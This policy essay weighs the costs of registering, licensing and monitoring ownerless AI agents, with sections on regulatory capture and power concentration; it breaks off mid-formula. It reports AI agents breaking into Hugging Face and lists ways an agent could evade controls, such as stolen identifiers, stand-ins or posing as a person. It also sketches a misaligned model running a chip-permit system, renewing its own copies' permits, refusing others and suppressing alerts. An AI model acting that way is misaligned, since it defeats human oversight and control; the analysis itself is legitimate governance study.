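Take some invented numbers. A million compliant operators each pay $100 to register their agents, which comes to $100 million. There are also 1,000 illicit agents, and registration stops a fifth of them, so the rule costs $500,000 for each of the 200 agents stopped. If half of those then find another route, only 100 remain stopped and the cost doubles to $1 million each. In general, with $n$ compliant operators, $N$ illicit agents, a share $s$ stopped at first and a share $r$ of those finding another route,

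$$\text{cost per agent stopped} = \frac{n\,c}{N\,s\,(1-r)}$$

The rule would be worth its cost if an ownerless agent typically did $3 million of damage, but if the damage were $50,000, the rule would cost 20 times what it saved. Whether the rule is perverse depends on what the 900 remaining agents paid to keep operating, not on the damage each does. If each bought a stolen identifier for $20, breaking the rule cost a fifth as much as obeying it.

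The cost per agent stopped depends heavily on $N$, the number of illicit agents, and rises to $100 million if there are ten instead of 1,000. Nobody has yet documented an ownerless agent, so a registration rule in force today would impose its full cost without stopping any.

### Registering phone cards

Prepaid SIM cards connect a phone to a network without a contract, and buyers in many countries once needed no identification. By July 2013, at least 80 countries had required buyers to register or were considering it, according to GSMA's *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013). Governments mostly wanted to stop criminals and terrorists from using phones anonymously, much as an agent registry would stop rogue AI agents from operating anonymously.

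GSMA reported in *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) no empirical evidence that compulsory registration directly reduces crime, though it represents mobile operators, which have to carry out the checks and so have an interest in opposing them. *Missed Connections*, a law-journal article, also finds no such evidence and adds that some case studies show the opposite effect. After the London bombings of July 2005, a group of British police, intelligence and telecoms experts concluded that registration "would not deliver any significant new benefits to the investigatory process".

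Missing evidence doesn't prove that registration has no effect, and there are some reported successes. Biometric Update's *Nigeria struggles to utilize biometric SIM registration to ID criminals* quotes a man who knew of three kidnapping investigations that had used the country's database successfully. Three is a small number for a national register, although investigators may not publicise every success.

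Evasion is the most likely explanation for the poor results. Criminals can steal phones, register SIM cards under false names, or use active cards from abroad on local networks. GSMA cites a report that some Australian criminals bought phone shops to secure a supply of untraceable cards. *SIM registration law failed to curb scams* (Mateo, 2024) reports that campaigners in the Philippines complained that their country's law had let fraudulent cards spread.

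Mexico has tried SIM registration three times. The first attempt began in 2009, and legislators repealed it three years later. The Senate noted that daily extortion calls had risen by 40% and kidnappings by 8% between 2009 and 2010. These figures do not show that registration made crime worse, since crime might have risen anyway. The Senate's other reasons are more persuasive. The senators reasoned that it was a mistake to expect criminals to use cards in their own names, and that a false entry could lead police to accuse someone whose identity had been stolen.

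In April 2022 the Supreme Court struck down a second register (SCJN 2022). In a separate opinion, *Voto Concurrente*, Justice Aguilar recalls the court's finding that existing measures were equally suitable and restricted rights less.

Mexico's government is now building a third register of mobile phone users. By mid-November 2026, Mexicans had linked 104 million numbers to their identities, about 87% of the lines that the regulator expects to register, according to Pulso's *CRT registra 104 millones de números celulares en México* (2026). Phone companies suspend unregistered lines except for emergency calls and a few other services, and the last deadline is 31 December. El Financiero's *Registro móvil golpea a Telcel, AT&T y Movistar* (2026) reports that the country lost 7.6 million lines in the first nine months of the year.

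Many of those lines were probably idle, since the regulator thinks 25 million numbers are out of use. A better measure of the burden is the 1.2 million suspended lines ending in 6 that customers have already reactivated, because those customers wanted a phone and lost service for a while. It is too early to know how the register has affected extortion.

More time to register does not help people who have no identity documents. GSMA cites a World Bank estimate from 2016 that 1.5 billion people had no official identity document. Rwanda cut off more than 485,000 SIM cards in 2013, even after postponing its deadline several times. Annan and Sanoh (2017) estimate in *Mobile infrastructure and rural business enterprises* that households in Niger that lost mobile service because of deactivation became about 33 percentage points less likely to run a business outside farming. That estimate covers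 households that lost service, not everyone who had to register, but it shows that $c$ can be much larger than a registration fee.

Repeal has rarely ended SIM-card registration. Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens?* names Mauritius as the only country that withdrew its rules in the period it reviewed. Mauritius replaced them with new ones, though it ordered operators to delete stored photographs.

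Better design might help. GSMA considers checks against a national identity register the most effective kind of SIM registration and the least prone to identity fraud. These checks raise $e$ because a false name no longer works, but a criminal can still pay someone else to buy the SIM card.

### Where users of restricted websites went

Studies of SIM registration rarely measure how many people got around it. Economists have done so for US laws that require pornography websites to check visitors' ages. Pornhub, the largest such site, blocked all visitors in most of the 25 states with these laws, while some rivals ignored the laws.

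Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans. They compared people in states where Pornhub closed with people in states where it had not, before and after each closure. The records identify a device's state without relying on its internet address, so they include people who used a virtual private network (VPN), software that makes a computer appear to be somewhere else. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular sites:

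| Hours | What happened to them |
|---|---|
| 50 | Stayed on sites that never complied |
| 30 | Continued on restricted sites, which the economists attribute to VPNs |
| 10 | Moved from restricted sites to sites that did not comply |
| 10 | Stopped |

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, a study of search data, found that searches for the main compliant site fell by 51% within three months, while searches for a site that didn't comply rose by 48.1%. Looking only at the compliant site would greatly overestimate the effect of age-verification laws.

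The panel included no children, whom the laws aim to protect, and it missed private browsing. Brown and colleagues could not see VPN use directly, so they inferred it from the time people still spent on blocked sites. They mostly measured the effect of a complete block, since Pornhub did not offer age checks in most of these states.

The last row of the table offers some support for controls. Evasion was easy and carried little risk of punishment, yet time spent on restricted sites still fell by a fifth. Even small obstacles matter because many people will not take the trouble to get around them. Such obstacles could deter someone who would release an ownerless agent on a whim, or make hosting one more expensive, just as the risk of detection raised costs for the Dutch cash smugglers.

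But the 10 hours that stopped were adults' hours, which the laws were not meant to prevent, so they are evidence both that friction works and that it burdens lawful users. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, calculates that age checks would have to deter minors more than 25 times as much as adults to be justified, if adults' rights count equally with the protection of minors. It doubts that they come close to that ratio, because surveys suggest that minors use VPNs more than adults do.

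Friction also affects software differently from people. A person may abandon a website after one tedious form, while an agent can easily fill in the form a thousand times. Delays and puzzles would do little to stop a capable agent. A higher hourly price for compute would matter much more, because the agent cannot avoid it by waiting or trying again.

### Ranking the proposed controls

Controls on computing power can cost evaders more than they cost people who comply. At $32 an hour, one copy of DeepSeek-R1 costs about $280,000 a year to run. Suppose that a cloud provider's identity check costs an honest customer $500 in time and paperwork. An ownerless agent that can't pass the check has to find a host that doesn't require one. If that host charges 15% more, the agent pays an extra $42,000 a year, which is 84 times the honest customer's cost.

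Paying a person to stand in for the agent would be cheaper. But even if the stand-in charged only $1,000, the agent would pay twice what an honest customer does, and a court could question the stand-in.

The advantage disappears for small customers. A student who rents one chip for a weekend pays $96, so the same check would cost more than five times her bill. She would probably give up, but an agent with stolen papers would not. Customer checks therefore avoid weighing more on the law-abiding only if they apply above a threshold and few hosts ignore the rules. If half the world's providers skipped the checks, those providers would have little reason to charge extra.

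The table ranks five versions of the controls, starting with the one least open to the objection.

| Control | Who bears the cost | Cheapest way around it for an ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for large chip purchases | A few data centres and their suppliers | Rent the chips or use stolen access |
| Customer checks on large cloud accounts | Companies with large bills | Pay a stand-in, or split the work among small accounts |
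| Customer checks on every cloud account | Students, hobbyists and small firms too | Use stolen papers or a host abroad |
| Compulsory registration of every agent | Anyone who uses an agent | Pose as a person |
| Licences for every chip that can run a model | Owners of gaming computers | Use a computer somebody already owns |

Chip licences rank first in the table partly because they place little burden on ordinary people. But they also do little about ownerless agents, which can run on chips that a licensed data centre bought lawfully. Checks on large cloud accounts work better against such agents, though they rank second for burden. A rule covering small models would require extending chip licences to gaming computers, which would move the licences from the top of the table to the bottom.

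Compulsory registration ranks low because an agent can avoid it very easily. If the rule applies only when agents open bank accounts or rent large servers, it resembles the cloud checks and shares their advantage.

### Whether a ban would create criminals

Ball's objection to banning all ownerless agents goes further, because he thinks a ban would push lawful agents into crime. Suppose 700 ownerless agents work lawfully and 300 are criminal, and a ban removes a fifth of each group, leaving 560 and 240. If more than 60 of the 560 (about 11%) then turn to crime, there will be more criminal agents than before the ban.

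That result depends on what the people behind the lawful agents would do. Those who care about the law might obey the ban and never release their agents, so the 700 might disappear instead of turning to crime. Ball's argument works best for agents that are already running and that nobody can recall, and for people who would release agents whatever the law said. In Hyperdimensional, he says he is highly uncertain how much crime to expect from ownerless agents, and that the answer depends partly on the incentives laws create.

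Ball's scheme would place some limits even on the ownerless agents that registered. He suggests restricting their ability to buy property and use physical machinery, so that none could buy a street and demolish it.

One of his options for the scheme would tie an agent's identity to its model, so that enough crimes by copies of one model would get every ownerless copy blacklisted. He hopes this would encourage agents that do AI research to design well-behaved successors. It would also punish lawful copies for other copies' crimes. A criminal might escape the blacklist by modifying an open-weight model and registering it as a new one, so this option has the same weakness as the rules it would replace.

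### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the hardest case for any of these controls, because no company can refuse an agent's requests and nobody can recall the copies.

A law against possessing or sharing a model that has already been published would be perverse. Universities and companies would delete their copies, while somebody planning to release an ownerless agent would keep their free copy. A rule about future models could work better if it applied before publication, because an illicit user would then have to steal the weights or train a comparable model. But it would fail if one capable developer anywhere published an equivalent.

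Governments that regulated only commercial services might then treat open-weight models as a loophole to close. The debate over age checks shows how. According to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), lawmakers in some places are already discussing bans on VPNs, which companies routinely use to connect their staff. The paper warns that lawmakers might also be tempted to block Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, and describes a proposed Californian law that would apply to every operating system, including free ones such as Linux. Each restriction would make evasion harder but would also burden people who had nothing to do with the original problem.

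Compute still limits what open weights make possible. Running DeepSeek-R1 on rented chips costs $768 a day, so an ownerless agent using it must rent enough computing power to fall within the reach of customer checks. A small model on a gaming computer that draws 500 watts uses 12 kilowatt-hours a day, which costs $1.80 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Checks on large accounts would miss an agent running this way, though for now a model that small might struggle to earn even $1.80 a day.

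## What established AI companies stand to gain

A rule that burdens start-ups and hobbyists more than large companies also protects the large companies from competition, so critics suspect their motives when they ask for strict rules. Economists have studied this suspicion for decades.

### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve the firms it regulates. Discussions of it usually start with George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which he argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

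Stigler's first example was the limit on oil imports, which cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year. He estimated that the oil industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer, so they preferred import controls, whose benefits newcomers could not dilute. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter it. He pointed out that the US airline regulator had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

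Producers tend to win contests over regulation because they are few and each has a lot at stake. Stigler took this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). AI fits this pattern because a licensing rule could be worth billions to a handful of developers, while someone who might one day have run a small model at home would hardly notice the loss.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor writing in ProMarket, argues that Stigler overstates his case. Within about a decade of Stigler's article, the United States had scrapped much of the regulation that protected airlines and trucking firms. Coglianese also says Stigler treats "the industry" as a single body, when businesses often want different rules. The theory is therefore better at predicting what firms will ask for than what they will get.

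Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how self-interested firms find allies. When Yandle reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, he expected businesses to welcome his efforts to cut costs, but some feared that he would succeed in removing the rules. He compared them to bootleggers who supported laws closing bars on Sundays because the laws shut down their legal competitors. Baptists supported the same laws out of conviction, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them.

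In the debate over AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear losing control of it. The bootleggers could include developers that want fewer rivals and security companies that would sell tools for tracking agents. One company can include both, since its researchers may be frightened while its lobbyists see an advantage.

### How a fixed cost favours size

Suppose a rule requires safety staff, an outside audit and a monitoring system that together cost $2 million a year. That is 40% of the revenue of a firm that earns $5 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of a firm that earns $20 billion. Some costs grow with the firm, so in general

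$$\text{share of revenue} = \frac{F}{R} + v$$

where $F$ is the fixed cost, $R$ is revenue, and $v$ is the cost that rises with each dollar of revenue. Only the first term favours large firms. Paperwork and committees mostly belong to $F$, while the computing power needed to monitor a model's activity belongs largely to $v$. Two rules with the same total cost can therefore affect competition very differently.

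Even a useful rule can favour large companies over small ones. The economist Sam Peltzman gives two examples, summarised by Conversable Economist (2022). Large drug companies can afford to prove that new drugs are safe and effective much more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the market.

### What the companies have asked for

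In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. He added that the rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source projects. Congress did not create the agency.

Two years later OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, a California bill that required large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. OpenAI warned Governor Gavin Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Anthropic endorsed the bill, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law covers companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

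In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the same law. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing and to meet stronger security requirements. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that specialises in AI control systems, told him that the extra staff and technology needed to comply could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers. His criticism carries some weight because stricter rules would probably bring customers to his own company.

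On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks Congress for common tests, independent assessments, stronger security and clear rules for reporting incidents. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants these duties to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. He also backs four California bills:

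- SB 813 would let the state designate independent organisations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors and require them to register.
- SB 1119 would require companion chatbots to check users' ages and protect children.
- AB 1864 would make companies that synthesise genes screen their orders.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that a well-resourced frontier developer already does everything on OpenAI's list, so the law would set a minimum that a large company "steps over" and a smaller one needs a new department to meet. This is a fair description of what happens to a company that grows large enough for the rules to apply, but a less fair one of their effect on start-ups, which Lehane would exempt.

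On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on each model, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The signatories also expect to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. The accord is voluntary, appoints no auditor, sets no testing method, and leaves the six large companies to draft the standards themselves.

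OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025. In 2026 it asked for the law to be extended, after it had started building the safeguards it wanted California to require. Capture theory would predict this, but the July break-in would also give a company good reason to change its mind, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

OpenAI's change of position on licensing counts against the simplest version of the regulatory capture argument. The licensing Altman called for in 2023 would have been the strongest barrier to new rivals, but by June 2026 OpenAI wanted mandatory government tests without giving regulators the power to block a release, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Ball thought this reasonable. In comments quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, he argues that open testing by a civilian agency would keep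 the process from becoming a licensing regime, and that the Trump administration's decision to classify its own process makes such a regime more likely. The Next Web reports that only the established companies have read the secret rules for the administration's reviews.

### Companies that profit from fewer rules

Many businesses would lose money if governments controlled AI more tightly. Nvidia earns more when more people can buy its chips. It criticized the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and later that year it argued publicly against kill switches in chips, saying hackers could exploit them. Meta, which has released open-weight models, opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill on the most advanced models, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Investors in start-ups also want low barriers to entry, because their companies have to compete with established ones.

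Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against state rules on AI, has pledged $5 million in the race for governor of Florida, according to The Next Web. Its backers include the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who contributed personally. Meanwhile, OpenAI's policy staff endorsed several state rules in California. The Next Web suggests that the two positions are consistent if what matters is which state rules pass.

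These companies also have good arguments. Open-weight models let hospitals and small firms use AI without sending their data to a large developer, and a lock inside every chip could fail or come under the control of the wrong people. Even Lehane says that open models can help with cybersecurity, and that OpenAI signed a letter supporting them. But a company that publishes a model or sells a chip rarely bears the consequences when a stranger uses it to do harm, so it has a reason to understate that harm.

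### Setting the standards for agents

Companies can also exclude rivals without any new law by controlling how agents prove their identity. Suppose a large shopping site accepts only agents with a certificate it recognises. If the site also offers its own shopping agent, it can choose a certificate that costs $2 million a year, or change the technical requirements so often that a start-up can't keep up.

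A payment network could do the same by refusing orders from agents that lack its own credential. Shops depend on a few card networks, so a start-up could not easily find another way to pay. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, has asked the Treasury to examine how to evaluate the payment systems emerging for agents, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

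Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, writes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that recommendation algorithms let platforms control what people see, and that agents could let them control what people do. A platform's shopping agent might steer users towards the products that earn the platform most. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity shows how hard it is to separate a platform's motives. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing which agents visit its site, but its own assistant, Alexa, could compete with Perplexity's.

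A platform can cite concern about rogue agents as a respectable reason to exclude its rivals. American telephone companies once similarly argued that equipment from other suppliers could damage the network. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission ruled in the Carterfone case that customers could attach their own devices, a decision that Goodman credits with encouraging competition and innovation.

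### The AI AGENT Act

Warner's AI AGENT Act would apply the same principle to agents. He released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The bill is before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The draft combines a registry with a right of access. The text, published as the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), applies to online platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. It works as follows:

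1. The provider of an agent registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which may accept the provider's own statement that it meets the rules. The FTC or an approved certifier evaluates the registration within 180 days.
2. A user authorises the agent to shop, post or change settings on a platform. The user can withdraw this permission.
3. The platform gives the agent access on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms". If the platform has its own agent, rival agents must get an equivalent interface.
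4. A platform that refuses an agent on security grounds must explain why to its provider and report the refusal to the FTC. The provider then has a period, provisionally 14 days, to fix the problem.
5. The provider can appeal, and the FTC can grant access if it finds the refusal arbitrary or unsupported.

Platforms would have to file their security standards with the FTC, which would publish them. They could charge only fees proportionate to the cost and risk of providing access. No single provider or platform could own a certifier or supply most of its income. These provisions would make it much harder for a shopping site to use an expensive certificate requirement against its competitors.

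Agents would also owe duties to their users. They could not act against a user's interests or sell the user's data, and they would have to keep a record of what they did. When setting a fine, the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation, so a breach that affected a million users would count as a million violations, while a hobbyist whose agent served only herself would face one. Unlike a fixed fee, this part of the cost rises with the number of users.

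Even so, the draft would leave established companies with some advantages. Registration covers people who run an agent only for themselves, so the hobbyist looking for bicycle parts would have to register before her agent could use a large platform's interface. Certification would count as evidence that a provider obeys the rules, which helps companies that can afford to get certified. The appeal clause sets no deadline for a decision, so a start-up could run out of money while it waited. Goodman warns that the European Union has struggled to enforce similar access rules against Apple and Meta.

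The draft would do less about ownerless agents. It covers only agents that a user has authorised, and CyberScoop reports that providers would have to link each one to its human operator. An ownerless agent has no operator, so it could not lawfully use the new interface. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft doesn't address agents that control a web browser and act as if they were the user. An ownerless agent could still enter a site that way.

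The FTC would gain the power to remove a provider from the registry. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in June 2026, a president can dismiss the FTC's members at will, so providers would also have to trust the president not to use the registry against them.

### Whether profit shows that the danger is invented

Some critics conclude that a company that gains from a rule must have invented the danger. To see whether this follows, let $D$ mean that the danger is real and $W$ that the company warns of it and asks for rules. By Bayes' rule,

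$$\frac{P(D \mid W)}{P(\text{not } D \mid W)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(W \mid \text{not } D)}$$

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger is real. A company that profits from rules might ask for them 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not. Its request then raises the probability that the danger is real from 50% to 60%. If the company would ask equally often in both cases, its request would leave the probability at 50%.

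The probability falls below 50% only if companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. That can happen, because a firm with a dangerous product may keep quiet to avoid lawsuits, as tobacco companies did for decades. But this doesn't fit OpenAI well, since it acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though admitting this exposed it to lawsuits and tougher rules.

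Hugging Face, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute have also reported incidents, so the evidence doesn't come only from OpenAI. METR did depend on OpenAI for access, but OpenAI's profits are not enough reason to dismiss all these accounts. Likewise, Nvidia and Meta have an interest in looser rules, but that doesn't prove that the danger is real.

Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI might gain an advantage and that the protections might still be necessary. Drug safety rules, for example, address a real danger and still favour large drug companies. AI companies' interests matter most in the details of a rule, such as who has to comply, what counts as compliance and who certifies it. Legislators can test a company's motives by offering a version of the rule that gives it no advantage, perhaps with free government testing and standards that anyone can use. If the company stops supporting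 the rule, it probably wanted the advantage.

AI companies' lobbying is also loosely connected to ownerless agents. OpenAI's September proposals cover developers' own models, and would not register every agent or license people who rent chips. The closest they come to identity checks on the public is SB 1119, which would require companion chatbots to check users' ages. Established companies might well profit from central control, but these proposals are weak evidence that the companies are asking for it.

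### Rules for the largest developers only

The simplest way to protect small firms is to exempt them. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 both do this with a $500 million revenue threshold. For a firm at that threshold, a fixed cost of $2 million is 0.4% of revenue, which is burdensome but not prohibitive. Such exemptions fit Stigler's observation that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, under the oil import limits, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, while the largest received only 3.8%.

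A revenue threshold, however, would miss a laboratory that had billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell. If legislators never adjusted the threshold for inflation, it would also gradually cover smaller firms, as the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash has come to cover smaller transactions.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, propose regulating companies according to what they spend, for example developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They estimate that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

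Supporters of a test based on a company's budget prefer it to limits on the computing power used to train a model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Its training almost certainly used fewer than the $10^{26}$ operations that SB 1047 would have set as its threshold. A company's budget changes more slowly than training methods do, and legislators can understand it more easily.

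| Test | Who has to comply | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | Developers with large sales | Well-funded laboratories with little to sell |
| Training above $10^{26}$ operations | Developers of the largest models | Developers of small but capable models |
| Research spending above $1 billion a year | A few frontier companies | Anyone using or adapting an existing model cheaply |

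A company might try to avoid the spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat linked companies as one in banking and labour law. They add that such a split would be obvious because there are so few firms to watch.

Regulating only a few companies makes it less likely that the rules will be captured to keep start-ups out, since start-ups would not have to pay to comply. But it makes another kind of capture more likely, because by Olson's argument five to ten firms can easily organise to press for weak rules. An independent auditor that the companies did not choose would reduce this risk, which is one reason to require more than the accord does.

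Ball and Ramakrishnan consider another objection more serious, that dangerous capabilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, whose developers and users spend far less than $1 billion. They admit they have no very good answer. They write that strict rules on using or possessing such models might be conceivable, but would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They put more hope in strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

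Ownerless agents would probably belong to this group. A spending test could cover a large developer's decision to publish a model's weights, but not a person who later ran that model on two rented servers. To cover that person, a government would also need rules for small users, and rules that imposed a fixed cost on them would do the most to protect established companies.

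## Power concentration as the competing risk

A company that profits from a rule can lose its advantage when a later government repeals it. The graver danger is that nobody can overrule the people who run the controls. Power is concentrated when a small group can decide for everyone else and nobody can check or remove that group. A central bank that sets interest rates for a whole country doesn't meet this definition if a parliament can change its mandate. Neither does the leader of a small sect, who may answer to nobody but decides only for its members.

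Power concentration differs from state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. A government that collects every tax it is owed can still lose elections and court cases. Market dominance is also different, because regulators can fine a dominant firm or break it up. So is ordinary law enforcement, where a judge can reopen an account that police closed for fraud, and the same rules apply to the government's allies.

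Registration, licensing and monitoring increase state capacity, but they concentrate power only if courts, legislators and voters cannot stop the officials in charge.

### From controls to abuse

Suppose banks and web hosts must refuse any unregistered AI agent. An opposition newspaper uses agents to sell subscriptions and pay freelancers. An official finds that the newspaper's registration lists an out-of-date model and revokes the registration. The newspaper's agents stop working that day, and its appeal takes three months.

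An official can abuse a registration rule by choosing whom to check, even if the mistake found is real. If 5% of a million registrations contain mistakes, an official could lawfully suspend 50,000 registrants. Staff who can read only 1,000 files a year would have to explain why they picked a newspaper's. With software that reads every file, the official could choose from a full list of registrants with mistakes.

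*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI's effects, argues that governments often don't fully use their legal powers because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labour would let leaders use those powers against selected opponents. This is the best documented kind of abuse because governments have already done it with older tools. For example, Uganda's authorities had banks freeze two civil society groups' accounts before an election.

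Insiders could also seize a permission system. If chips stop working unless an authority renews their permits, the people who hold the signing key decide which AI systems run. They could let their rivals' permits lapse and renew their own. Forethought expects three conditions to make coups easier:

- AI workers in the army or government obey one leader.
- AI systems have secret loyalties that nobody detects.
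- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as hacking and strategy.

Controlling the permits would give insiders exclusive access to advanced AI, because they could deny everyone else the computing power to run comparable models. It would not give them an army, and the police could still arrest them. The danger therefore grows if governments also hand military and police work to AI, which the 2026 proposals for agents do not require.

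Splitting the key among several people helps if they are independent. Suppose that each keyholder has a 10% chance of joining a plot. With one keyholder the risk is 10%. If a permit needs three signatures out of five, the plotters need at least three recruits:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{5-k} \approx 0.9\%$$

But if one president appoints all five and can dismiss them at will, their decisions are not independent, and the risk could return to nearly 10%.

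A misaligned AI could take over the same system without any human planning it. An authority that renews permits every hour for millions of chips would have to automate the work, and might well use AI for it. A misaligned model in that position could renew the permits of its own copies, refuse permits to models that might expose it, and suppress alerts. Several independent systems might catch one another's failures, but a single system lacks that check.

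No AI has done anything like this, and METR's findings from early 2026 suggest that none could have resisted a determined shutdown at the time. The July break-in is still a small warning, because the weak point was an internal service that all the agents shared.

A human coup could lead to an AI coup. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who seized power with AI would have to trust it and could not easily use humans to control it. Forethought thinks a coup using deceptively misaligned systems might succeed until those systems took power themselves. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in September 2025, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the end point, a world in which a handful of superintelligent systems effectively control everything.

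### How long a concentrated power could last

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether a totalitarian government could last indefinitely. He uses "totalitarian" for regimes that try to remake human behaviour by force, such as Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China. Such regimes killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last long.

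Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes did not fall because they worked badly. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions starved, and conditions were comparatively good when reforms began. It took military defeat to remove the Nazis. The weak point in the Soviet Union and China was succession, as the old leaders died and less committed ones replaced them.

The new leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could hide this from its future leaders by cutting off the outside world, but then it would fall behind its neighbours and become easy to conquer. Caplan concludes that a regime could escape this dilemma if no free countries were left, whether one state ruled the world or a few totalitarian states divided it, because its leaders would see no better alternative and it would have no freer rivals to fall behind.

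Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year already kept the Soviet public in fear. He worries more about technology that solves the succession problem, such as brain scans that expose sceptics within the ruling party, or drugs that keep a dictator alive. AI could be another such technology. Forethought suggests that coup leaders might stay in power indefinitely by deploying AI systems to pursue their goals.

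Caplan put numbers on the danger that a world totalitarian government would emerge within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000:

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

He admits these are guesses. The ratio between the last two is more informative than either figure because it shows how much he relies on independent countries as a safeguard. In his view, a national compute licence, however strict, adds little to the risk of permanent tyranny as long as other countries remain free. A treaty that let one body switch off chips everywhere would be more dangerous, though still well short of a world government.

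Caplan also warns that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could become the reason to create a world government. He accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed, but he thinks people have usually underrated moderation and inaction.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect better against a totalitarian one than the present system. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and that if it later decayed there would be no free country left outside it. They also disagreed about whether a nation could use an AI breakthrough to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought modern communications would stop it from keeping a monopoly for long enough. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* takes the possibility more seriously. It describes how, if AI progress became fast enough, the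 first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, might become a de facto world government.

### One AI project or several

The choice between central and dispersed control also arises for the companies that build AI. Some Americans have called for a single national project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Advocates expect that one project would end the race between Western companies and be easier to protect from theft.

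Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds both benefits of a merger uncertain. China might respond by speeding up its own work, and a single project would be a more attractive target for thieves. The harm is clearer. A merger would remove the rival developers who have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and it would tie the remaining developer more closely to the US government. It would also remove the commercial pressure to sell good models to the public, so outsiders would have weaker AI to defend themselves with.

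A government could write safeguards into the project's charter, but Forethought points out that a policy is easier to abandon than a competitor is to remove. Its best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, but it stresses that the answer is very unclear. The 2025 report on coups advises governments to avoid centralisation "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks".

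A supporter of strict controls believes that centralisation meets that condition because it is necessary to reduce another risk, so applying the advice requires comparing the two risks.

### When dispersed AI is the greater danger

Every additional group with powerful AI is another chance for somebody to release something disastrous. If each of $n$ independent developers has a probability $p$ of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

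$$1-(1-p)^n$$

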